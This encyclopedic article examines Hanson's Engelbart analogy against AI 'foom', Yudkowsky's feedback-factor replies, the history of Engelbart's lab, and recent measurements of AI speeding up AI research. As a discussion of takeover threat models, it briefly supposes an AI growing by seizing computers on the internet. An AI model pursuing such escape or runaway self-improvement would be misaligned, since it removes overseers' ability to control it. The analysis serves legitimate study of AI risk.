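# Robin Hanson's "Engelbart as UberTool?": a historical test of AI foom

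## Hanson's argument from Engelbart

"Engelbart as UberTool?" is a blog post that the economist Robin Hanson published on November 13, 2008. It questions the prediction, usually called foom, that a single AI could improve itself so fast, over weeks or even hours, that it would leave everyone else far behind. Hanson compared this with the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose laboratory in California gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, and whose staff built computer tools to help them build better ones. Hanson thought Engelbart's team had tried a similar kind of self-improvement with people and computers, and had never come close to taking over the world.

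Hanson teaches at George Mason University. In 2008 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog mostly about errors of reasoning. Late that year they argued about foom in about fifty posts, a few of them by guests. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange, with the two men's own comments under each post. The Engelbart posts come at the start, before either man had set out his full position.

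The word "foom" imitates the sound of gas catching fire. Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea to I. J. Good, who had proposed an "intelligence explosion" in which a smart mind makes itself smarter. A few days after the Engelbart posts, Hanson summarized the reasoning as he understood it. A machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, which human brains cannot do in practice. It may improve slowly at first, but it speeds up as it gets smarter. A faster-growing system eventually overtakes a slower one, so within days one computer might go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would rise this suddenly, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

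Foom is a claim about an AI's capability and implies nothing about its motives. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky hopes for a foom by an AI whose values stay fixed through a billion changes to its own code.

### Three posts in four days

Hanson began on November 12 with "Fund UberTool?", which does not mention AI. He defined one type of tool as "aiding" another if people use the first when they improve the second. A lathe that cuts parts for a better lathe aids its own kind. Aid can also form a cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A. Such cycles are an ordinary source of economic growth. When a cycle is short and each link is strong, its tools improve together unusually fast, in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement.

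Most storms soon run out. Hanson wrote that no more than three in human history have been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. A later post names the major transitions he had in mind as humans, farming and industry. He had given their doubling times that June in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article for a general audience: about 250,000 years for the number of human hunter-gatherers, about 900 years for the farming population, and about 15 years for the industrial economy.

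He then asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reading a business plan. In the plan, UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that aid one another. It will spend millions pushing them through a storm, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main improvements for its own tool developers. It will stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even that chance. Some readers answered as real investors might, and wanted a working prototype, the opinion of outside experts and a list of useful intermediate stages. One objected to the secrecy, arguing that every past storm had depended on the outside world for money and feedback.

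The next day Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closer to carrying out such a plan than anyone else he knew of. Soon after computers appeared, Engelbart had seen that computer tools were especially well suited to improving one another, and he had described in detail what those tools would look like. He then led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years and built working systems. Hanson asked, without answering, whether this was not "a perfect storm for a tool-takeoff scenario", and what odds of taking over the world one could reasonably have given the team.

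Hanson answered them on November 15 in *Friendly Teams* (2008). He grants that Engelbart's ideas had important legacies, but says the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything." It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. More importantly, its tools did not seem to have made it "radically productive, even at the task of improving their tools." Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are not enough to make most tools effective. This point about the spread of knowledge bears on how far any one team can get ahead. The post closes with some people's fear that a few AI minds, or just one, could improve so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Hanson asks why anyone who finds UberTool's plan implausible should find that story easier to believe.

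### The argument in steps

Hanson made his case largely through questions. As premises and a conclusion it comes to this:

1. If a small group could ever break away from the rest of the world by privately improving its tools with those same tools, the likeliest group to do it would have very general tools, a tight aid cycle, an early start and skilled people.
2. Engelbart's team had all of these.
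3. Engelbart's team displaced almost nothing, and its tools did not make it dramatically better even at toolmaking.
4. No other small team is known to have gained sudden power in this way.
5. A small team of AIs, or one AI, that improves itself is a case of the same kind, unless someone can name a difference that matters.
6. So the chance that such an AI takes over the world should start out low, and whoever thinks it high has to supply the difference.

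In Hanson's argument, the failure of one favorable case is a reason to lower the prior, or starting probability, for similar cases. How far to lower it depends on what one believed before. If someone believes that half of all teams as well placed as Engelbart's would break away, the failure had a probability of 0.5 on that view and close to 1 on a skeptic's view, so by Bayes's rule the odds in favor of the bolder view fall by half. If someone believes that only one such team in ten would break away, the odds fall by just 10%, and it would take about 22 independent failures in equally favorable cases to cut them tenfold. Engelbart's failure is therefore strong evidence against the view that aid cycles run away as a rule, but much weaker evidence against the view that they might do so now and then.

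The argument therefore depends heavily on Hanson's statement that he could not recall any other team that had done it. One reader proposed the Nazi leadership, with propaganda as its tools, and Hanson replied that those tools had been useful but did not seem to have improved each other much. Years later, in a LessWrong thread that reintroduced the posts, *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a reader offered the atomic bombs of August 1945, and another pointed out that the United States was not a small team. The bombs also did little to help anyone build better bombs. Hanson never denied that small groups sometimes seize disproportionate power. His claim is about doing so with tools that improve each other, and these are poor counterexamples to it.

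A different comment under *Friendly Teams* raises a stronger objection, because it questions what exactly failed. The reader wrote that computers were in fact a set of tools that improved one another and became very powerful in a short time, but that most of the innovation came from people other than Engelbart. On this account, the aid cycle worked, but it ran through the whole computer industry instead of one laboratory. Engelbart's failure could therefore mean that better tools speed up toolmaking only weakly, or that the gains are real but no one can keep them to themselves. Either would make UberTool fail, but they have different implications for AI, which might differ from Engelbart's laboratory in only one of these respects.

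Hanson concluded only that one machine was unlikely to go through the whole series of innovations by itself, unnoticed, and come out on top. He credited Engelbart with never having suggested that his team might take over the world, even with more money. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent. In the IEEE Spectrum article he even argued that, if the next transition resembled the last two, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. He expected that growth to be spread across an economy full of machine workers.

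### Yudkowsky's first replies

Yudkowsky first commented under "Fund UberTool?", before Engelbart came up. To convince him, he wrote, UberTool would have to do something on the order of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a bar. If an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect a smaller impact than farming's. He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose managers talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan would not behave that way.

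This reply rejects the claim that Engelbart was a favorable case. A mouse and a hypertext system are fine inventions, but nobody would rank them with the brain. However, the reply judges an innovation by its size, which is hard to judge before its consequences are known. An investor in 1962 would have had little evidence for deciding whether interactive computing was a bigger innovation than farming.

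In a comment under *Friendly Teams*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred," and said he did not mean farming or industry. Four days later he described the first, the origin of life, when one self-copying molecule began a search process that no other matter on Earth was carrying out. A comment he made in between suggests that the second was the human brain. If two takeovers have happened, Engelbart's failure alone cannot show that takeovers do not happen, and Hanson needs to explain why AI is more like Engelbart's case than like those two.

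Hanson replied with one sentence and a link to a post from June. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) applies what psychologists call the outside view: a forecaster sets aside the details of the case in hand and looks at how similar cases turned out. The cases here are the earlier jumps in growth, and the question is how much the first movers gained over everyone else. He had assembled the figures a day earlier, in *History of Transition Inequality* (Hanson, 2008). Early humans passed through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone now alive. The first farmers gained less. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20–50% of the later population and the previous inhabitants the rest, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western Europe, where industry began, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500.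 Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them, and concluded that they had gained less than a factor of 2.5 in relative numbers. (Half divided by 18% is closer to 2.8, which hardly affects the argument.)

He suggested three reasons for the decline. Fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so a leader has less time to outbreed its rivals before they catch up. People have become better at sharing information, so a new idea can spread without its owners displacing everyone else. And economies have come to depend on each other over larger areas, so Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected moderate inequality at the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world."

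Hanson did not dispute that near-total takeovers had happened. He answered that conditions had since changed. That answer has some force, but the trend behind it rests on three or four data points and measures inequality by counting descendants. One reader of the figures in *History of Transition Inequality* objected that the inequality that matters is in power, and Hanson himself noted that Western Europe had gained more in economic output than in numbers. He also conceded that the argument from generations is sensitive to changes in how long a generation lasts. A program that can copy itself in minutes would shorten a generation greatly. Another reader, commenting on *Outside View of Singularity*, doubted that information would keep leaking as it had, because farming and industrial methods are easy to copy, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

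Yudkowsky began his own answer on November 16. He thought human brains differed from Engelbart mainly in "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes input for its next round of work. Hanson said he was not sure he understood the term, and did not see that AIs would build on their own gains any more than human tool teams did.

### The objection to analogy

A commenter called Derekz made a more general objection under *Friendly Teams*, arguing that an AI is not Doug Engelbart and that the failure of one does not imply the failure of the other. Derekz wrote that analogy may be a good source of ideas but "is not a valid inference method," and that it would be even worse to conclude from the difference between the two that an AI could succeed where Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he doubted whether anyone knows what reasoning without analogy would be like.

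That defense is weak, because this analogy may be bad even if everyone uses analogies. Hanson gave a better answer on November 19, in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy". Any comparison selects some features, and the right ones depend on the question. Comparing a hammer with a mask by texture and color is superficial if one wants to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but appropriate if one wants to hang it on a wall. He claimed that economists who study growth and innovation had already worked out which features matter when a system's capability feeds its own growth, and had tested them on many cases.

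Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) he called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people have died of it, or because we know how it affects the junction between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky argued that only the second kind of prediction can be trusted with something new. He thought that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together nearly determines the conclusion in advance. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he later called this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the past cases that suit it and nothing decides between them. Hanson protested that his case had never rested on projecting past growth jumps alone.

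The complaint applies more to the long series of growth transitions than to Engelbart. Hanson chose Engelbart because the laboratory's tools were supposed to help it make better tools, which is the same causal loop that foom depends on and more than a surface resemblance. But the laboratory's loop may not have been complete enough for a fair test. A reader in the later LessWrong thread thought a company like UberTool would fail because it put nearly everything into productivity and too little into growth, and was too small to afford the research. An AI might also grow by taking over computers on the internet, and with no humans in the loop it might find easy improvements that nobody had looked for.

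In 2008, another reader had already made the point about humans. The reader argued that the mouse sped up all later work on computers but could not write Windows XP by itself. Producing Windows XP still took factories, money and tens of thousands of hours of skilled labor, whereas each version of a self-improving AI would be enough by itself to produce the next. Hanson asked why an AI should be so much more self-sufficient than a team of people with tools, since it too would need chips, electricity and probably ideas from outside.

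## What Engelbart's laboratory planned and what happened

Engelbart (1962) set out the plan that Hanson later compared with UberTool's in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report he wrote for the US Air Force while working at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization in Menlo Park, California. He held that people already think with the help of language, physical tools, working methods and training, and that engineers could redesign all of these together as one system. He expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others, and thought the total gain could be comparable to the gain in personal mobility since horses and sailboats. In a fictional scene, a user of the future system guesses that three people working through it are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it.

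### The plan of 1962

The research had to start with one kind of worker, and Engelbart recommended computer programmers. Several of his nine reasons concern convenience. A programmer can work alone on realistic problems, needs little reference material, already uses a computer, and handles text with an exact grammar that a computer can process. A programmer's effectiveness is also easier to measure than most people's, because a program either works or does not. Programming is hard enough to be a serious test, and programmers would be quick to adopt a system that helped them. The ninth reason, the important one for foom, is that the research itself depended on programming, so better tools for programmers would speed it up.

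Engelbart called this the plan's "basic regenerative feature". His researchers were making tools for people who deal with complex intellectual problems, and they were such people themselves. He later named the strategy bootstrapping. It resembles Hanson's lathe that cuts parts for a better lathe, except that Engelbart assumed the first group would improve its software and methods but leave the computer itself much as it was.

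Engelbart had earlier recommended controlled experiments with trained test subjects and careful records. By 1962 he preferred to simply tell a group of four to six people, or several such groups, to get better at whatever programming their own research required. They would build quick, rough tools and use those to build better ones. He kept only enough formal method for the group to recognize an improvement and to choose between competing ideas. He thought progress would be visible without sophisticated measurements, because members would finish a working program sooner, or would understand and repair an existing one more quickly. If no gains were obvious "after a year or so", the group should bring in more science.

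That test can show whether tools help, but not whether the gains compound. Suppose new tools make a team 10% faster in the first year. Eleven years later, the team is still only 10% faster if that was a one-time gain, but slightly more than three times as fast if it gained another 10% every year. The two cases look the same after the first year, so telling them apart requires repeated measurement.

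Once the first group had shown that the idea worked, Engelbart wanted to divide the program. One activity, A2, would go on "lifting itself by the bootstraps" by making tools for the program's own researchers. Another, A3, would turn the results into practical systems for outsiders, starting with programmers. A3's first general product would include a toolmaker's kit so that customers could extend the system themselves. Engelbart thought that by then the most critical problem might be getting people to accept and apply the new techniques.

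UberTool has an equivalent of A2 but nothing like A3. It keeps its best tools private, while Engelbart planned to give customers even the means of making tools. His failure to dominate any industry is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a company that tried to dominate one. The case is better evidence about A2, and about whether a team that kept improving its own tools got faster and faster at improving them.

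### The laboratory from 1963 to 1977

Engelbart had trouble finding sponsors. One agency turned him down in 1961 because it doubted he could hire good enough programmers in Palo Alto, so far from the centers of computing, he recalled in a mid-1980s talk on the laboratory's history (the talk follows *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*). In early 1963 he won support from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon agency that was starting to fund interactive computing. ARPA wanted him to work over a data link to a shared computer in Santa Monica, and the first year produced little. NASA money then saved the project and helped pay for the laboratory's own equipment. An Air Force research center at Rome, New York, later became the third main sponsor.

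*Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Evans, 1969) lists one ARPA contract of $1,515,222 for the two years from April 1968, or about $760,000 a year. Engelbart remembered a staff of about 18 in 1969, growing to about 45 by 1976. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), a history of the laboratory's decline, puts the team at some 30 people by 1969.

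By 1968 the staff were doing their daily work on NLS, the oN-Line System. A user sat at a screen with a keyboard, a mouse and a small five-key pad for typing with one hand. NLS let people write and rearrange documents, jump between linked passages, mix text with diagrams, and keep program code together with its documentation. On December 9, 1968, Engelbart demonstrated it for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco. From the stage, he used the laboratory's computer about 30 miles away, while a projector showed his display on a 20-foot screen. He also shared the display with a colleague in Menlo Park, whose face appeared on part of the screen. Irby, who was in the audience, went to the laboratory the following week, refused to leave without seeing Engelbart's chief engineer, and got a job there. Engelbart expected everyone to start "augmenting" after the demonstration, but hardly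 anyone did.

Engelbart looked for users on the ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet. His laboratory became its second site, and he volunteered to run its information center, hoping that the network's researchers would become the next community of NLS users. Bardini and Friedewald recount that most of them wanted only a library. NLS's elaborate mail system never caught on outside the laboratory because simpler mail programs were available. Serving outsiders also made the laboratory's own tools worse in one respect, because the staff gave up their fast local displays and built-in graphics, on principle, to use the same remote service as their clients. The needs of A3 were now setting back A2, which Engelbart had planned as A3's supplier.

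Chief engineer Bill English, leading programmer Jeff Rulifson and others left in 1970–71 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). During the 1970s, Irby and several more colleagues also worked there on a personal workstation that used many of the laboratory's ideas. In January 1972 Engelbart put the remaining staff into compulsory weekly discussion groups, where some complained that the laboratory's goals were unclear and that it was turning from research into a service operation. Several staff members then took courses from Erhard Seminars Training, a self-improvement movement, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald treat this episode as the beginning of the collapse, although for its later stages they rely heavily on a fictionalized account by Jacques Vallée, a computer scientist.

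Accounts differ on when the funding ended. Bardini and Friedewald write that ARPA stopped its funding in 1974. Engelbart remembered significant support from ARPA and the Air Force until 1977, but said that from 1974 it went increasingly to projects that other people had chosen, and that his own program "virtually stopped". Hanson writes that the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, which seems somewhat too early. By Engelbart's figures, the staff was still growing in 1976, but he had lost control over what it worked on.

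By mid-1974 the laboratory was offering NLS to outsiders by subscription, according to its 1976 report *Knowledge Workshop Development*. In 1977 SRI sold the system to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare renamed it AUGMENT and marketed it for office work. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas acquired Tymshare in 1984.

### Did NLS speed up toolmaking?

In the mid-1960s, Engelbart's team ran computer-controlled experiments comparing devices for selecting text on a screen. They recorded speed and added a penalty for errors, and the mouse consistently performed best. However, a programmer who can point faster does not necessarily finish the next version of NLS much sooner.

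The best example of bootstrapping came around 1970, when the laboratory moved NLS to a new computer. The programmers wrote the new version inside the old one. They used their own compiler-writing program to produce a compiler that ran on the old machine and generated code for the new one. They sent the result over the ARPANET to a similar machine at the University of Utah for testing. Engelbart wrote in his own history that the move took a "remarkably short time", which the team credited partly to the network and partly to NLS. He didn't say how many weeks it took or estimate how long it would have taken without NLS.

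Two later studies examined NLS in use. *Experimental Development of a Small Computer Augmented Information System* (1973) looked for weaknesses in the tools, to balance the general enthusiasm for them. *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1974), by staff member James Bair, combined observations of behavior with a controlled measurement of attitudes and an analysis of communication. People who like a system and exchange more messages through it do not necessarily write programs faster.

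The laboratory seems never to have measured how much NLS sped up its own toolmaking. Neither Engelbart's history nor Bardini and Friedewald's gives a figure, though there may be one among the more than 30,000 documents the staff filed electronically in five years. The apparent lack of a measurement is surprising, since Engelbart had chosen programmers partly because their effectiveness was easy to measure.

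In a memo from November 1973, staff member Donald Wallace granted that there had been some progress, but wrote that most people agreed "a breakthrough in computer programming is necessary and maybe long overdue." The laboratory had by then been working on the problem for ten years. The memo is indirect evidence that NLS had not made its programmers several times faster, since one of them would then have been unlikely to write this. The evidence is not conclusive, because Wallace also had a reason to make the claim. According to Bardini and Friedewald, he was justifying the confusion in the laboratory as a way of making such a breakthrough more likely.

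The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, credits his small team with more breakthrough innovation "than perhaps any such lab before or since" and presents bootstrapping as his most important achievement. Elsewhere, it attributes much of the laboratory's creative record to everyone on the team working in the new way. Hanson, by contrast, thought the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

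Both could be right, because the institute is judging the importance of the inventions and Hanson the speed of toolmaking. A talented team that enters an almost empty field with government money can collect many firsts without any feedback from its tools. Strong feedback should have made the team far more productive as its tools improved. Yet the mouse and the core of NLS date from 1968 or earlier, when the staff was at its smallest. The larger staff of the 1970s added multiple windows, shared screens, a permanent archive of electronic mail and a way for programs on different computers to call one another. These were good additions, but they don't show that the team's progress was accelerating. The comparison favors Hanson only mildly, because by then some of the best toolmakers had left and outside clients were taking up much of the team's time.

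### Why it did not take off

Engelbart had expected obvious gains within a year or so, and he had about eleven years of support before his sponsors redirected the work. The loss of funding explains why the program ended, but not why toolmaking had failed to take off before then. If the gains had been compounding slowly, they could have looked unimpressive for a long time, and the laboratory would be an interrupted test that could not count for much against foom. Hanson's imaginary investors might have waited in that case. But sponsors who saw programming get steadily faster would also have had a strong reason to keep funding the work.

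Alan Kay, a leading researcher at PARC, blamed the training that NLS required. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* quotes him, via a book by Bardini, as saying that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and that "most people don't want to learn the violin." Engelbart thought that people overrated the difficulty. His six-year-old children had learned the code for the five-key pad in less than a week, and he compared systems that need no learning to tricycles. Kay's explanation may well account for the public's indifference, but it does not explain slow progress inside the laboratory, where the staff already knew how to use NLS.

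Macroresilience argues that employers usually have no reason to want professionals to take as much trouble as musicians do. A firm cares about the performance of the whole system, and it can often do better with a smarter machine and a less skilled operator, who is cheaper and easier to replace. Engelbart also faced a simpler obstacle. By 1975–76 NLS could produce pages that combined text and drawings, but customers needed a terminal costing $10,000 or $15,000 to use this feature, and few people wanted to buy something they had never had.

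Engelbart's tools required long training and demand for them was low, so the case is a poor test of whether a group with much better tools could displace everyone else. Engelbart was trying to persuade other people to adopt his tools, while UberTool would keep its tools and sell what it made with them. UberTool would therefore need to become radically better at toolmaking, but would not need customers for its tools. So Hanson's observation that Engelbart's team did not become radically better at toolmaking matters more than his observation that it displaced almost nothing.

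The remaining explanation is that the feedback was weak. If NLS eased only a small part of the work of inventing better tools, more money and more willing customers would not have produced a takeoff. Yudkowsky argued this on Overcoming Bias, saying that most of the hard mental work happened in the programmers' brains, where software could not help. If he is right, the case is a fair test of what people can gain by using their tools to build better ones, but not necessarily of what an AI could gain by improving itself.

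Weak feedback fits the laboratory's best years better than the other explanations do. Around 1969 the laboratory had money, its strongest people and a staff fluent in NLS, yet there is no sign of runaway improvement. This period was short, because NLS was in full daily use only from about 1968 and staff began leaving for PARC in 1970. An explosive gain would have shown up even in that time, but a team that was not measuring its own speed could easily have missed a gain of 10% a year, which adds up to about a third over three years.

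## How strongly better tools speed up toolmaking

In his main reply to Hanson, on November 26, 2008, Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool, and he attributed this to weak feedback. Two days earlier, he had introduced a number for the strength of such feedback, which he took from nuclear physics.

### The feedback factor

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The feedback factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another split. The reaction grows if k is above 1, but if k is below 1, each generation of splits is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out.

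Small differences in k near 1 therefore matter a great deal. At k = 0.9994, one split leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) splits, or about 1,670, before the chain ends. At k = 1.0006, the sum grows without limit. Fermi pulled out a control rod in stages, and until the last pull, the radiation rose and leveled off each time. The last pull raised k to 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down.

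For tools, k is the average amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement sets off. Yudkowsky called the analogy with neutrons inexact. Unlike neutrons, discoveries differ from one another, and nobody has a common unit for counting them.

Foom requires short rounds as well as a k well above 1, because growth also depends on how long each round takes. Rounds could be short if, for example, an AI can rewrite its software without waiting for a new chip factory. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came out late, and that k would have been only 0.9946 without them. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without the late neutrons, its reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares ordinary economic growth to a k slightly above 1, and thinks Hanson expects roughly the same of an economy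 with AI.

Yudkowsky's example of a loop that fails is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, the new version usually produces the same output in less time, so running it on itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky allowed for a compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. Suppose its first pass makes it 20% faster. It can then try more optimizations in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original, and the one after that is 24.8% faster. The successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the speed can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the original.

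This loop stops at 25% even though no human takes part in it. Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It had rules of thumb for inventing new ones, and could also revise the rules it used for revising. It won a war-game championship but eventually ran out of useful changes to make to itself, even with Lenat's help.

### The work that tools did not reach

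Engelbart had written enthusiastically about cutting and pasting text on a screen. Yudkowsky agreed that this was better than using a typewriter, but asked how much of the mental work of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter. If Engelbart overestimated that share by a factor of ten, a tool he expected to improve writing by 20% would improve it by only 2%. The rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that the writer cannot observe or change. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of inventing new uses for computers.

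He imagined a 50% gain in productivity that led to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Such a team ends up about 67% more productive than it started, which is useful but not a takeoff. A mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click would have been different, because it would have improved the thinking that produced the next mouse.

This is the difference between Engelbart's team and an AI that Hanson had asked for. An AI that can rewrite its own methods of reasoning can, in principle, use its tools to change any part of itself. But EURISKO suggests that being able to change its own code is of little use to a program that can't find good changes.

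### Hanson's two objections

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computers, and asked in a comment whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky replied that 10% had been a generous guess at how much computers add to intelligence, and that computers obviously help far more with some tasks. He said the "reinvestable" part of that help was what mattered, meaning the part that goes into tools for making still better tools. He noted that some programmers still swore by Emacs, an old text editor, and doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

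The mouse is a convenient example for Yudkowsky, since Hanson had asked about computer tools in general. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (December 5, 2008) has a better test. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers gained only computing power. He guessed that the number of transistors on a chip would then double every 17 months instead of every 18. Ten years of doubling every 18 months is about a hundredfold improvement, so on his guess a hundred times as much computing power would speed up chip development by about 6%. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, chips 64 times as fast would make them work 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky called this second kind of loop strong recursion. The loop has to repeat, and a gain in output has to substantially raise the rate of further gains.

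One reader objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky thought Intel could link many old machines together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Hanson compared having computers with having none, while Yudkowsky asked what somewhat better computers would add for people who already had good ones. Computers can be indispensable without being what limits progress. Yudkowsky's comparison is the right one for estimating k at a mature company like Intel. It is less clearly right for Engelbart in 1962, because his programmers started with almost no interactive tools, and the first improvements may have been worth far more than later ones.

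Hanson's other objection concerned the word "recursion". Yudkowsky had defined adding a recursion as rewriting a process y = F(t), in which progress depends on time, as dy/dt = F(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. Steady earnings, y = At, become dy/dt = Ay and grow exponentially. If chip speeds grow as e^t and the researchers run on the chips, the equation becomes dy/dt = e^y. The first doubling then takes 18 months, the second 9, the third 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many fit into three years. Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, because physical limits would intervene, and he noted that with poor enough returns the rewritten process can be slower than the original.

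Hanson pointed out that, on this definition, a process either has the recursion or lacks it, so Yudkowsky could not say that Engelbart had "not enough of" it. He also complained that the model left out items found in even the simplest standard models of growth. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had lacked a strong and sustained recursion. He compared Engelbart's use of scientific skill to develop computer technology to buying "bonds" with a low return, because the technology added little to that skill and the added skill did not produce much more technology.

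Hanson was right about the definition, and the reply improves on it by in effect replacing it with a rate of return. But its bond and reactor analogies imply different futures. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, while a low return that is always reinvested compounds indefinitely. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an investor who reinvests 80% of a 5% coupon gains 4% a year. Engelbart's laboratory could have been improving at that rate without anyone there noticing.

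Nobody can calculate k for Engelbart's laboratory without a measurement of how much NLS sped up toolmaking. Yudkowsky's 20%, 10% and 2% are illustrations, and he admitted to "reading heavily between the lines of one single paper" by Engelbart. Using weak feedback to explain why the laboratory never took off would be circular if that failure were the only evidence for weak feedback. The argument about hidden mental work gives some independent support, and also implies that a tool that does part of the thinking should speed up toolmaking much more than NLS did.

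### AI tools in AI research

AI companies now have such tools. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results with an automatic test, and uses the best versions as starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to make one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%, so the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. A model thus helped to train its successors, but a 1% saving does little to help the next model find another. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimize such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, which may matter more because it frees engineers for other research.

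The broadest evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

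METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

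Only that last figure bears on Engelbart, and it is the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Benchmark progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on a similar index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So a new training approach can nearly double the pace without any loop in which AI improves AI. But METR's baseline starts at about that time, so the speed-up METR found probably came on top of the earlier one.

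If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the arithmetic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

- A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.
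- Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary gain is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's tenfold figure. But self-reports tend to run high, and Cotra derived the tenfold figure from METR's doubling, so it is not separate evidence that the doubling happened. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) warned that measures of speed probably overstate the value of the work, partly because AI makes it easy to do extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

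Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about office workers has resurfaced over AI-assisted coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding can only double the pace of research. Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* estimates a gain of more than twofold from the same figure, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The gap between eightfold and twofold is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind with Engelbart, although a twofold gain in research is still far more than his 2%.

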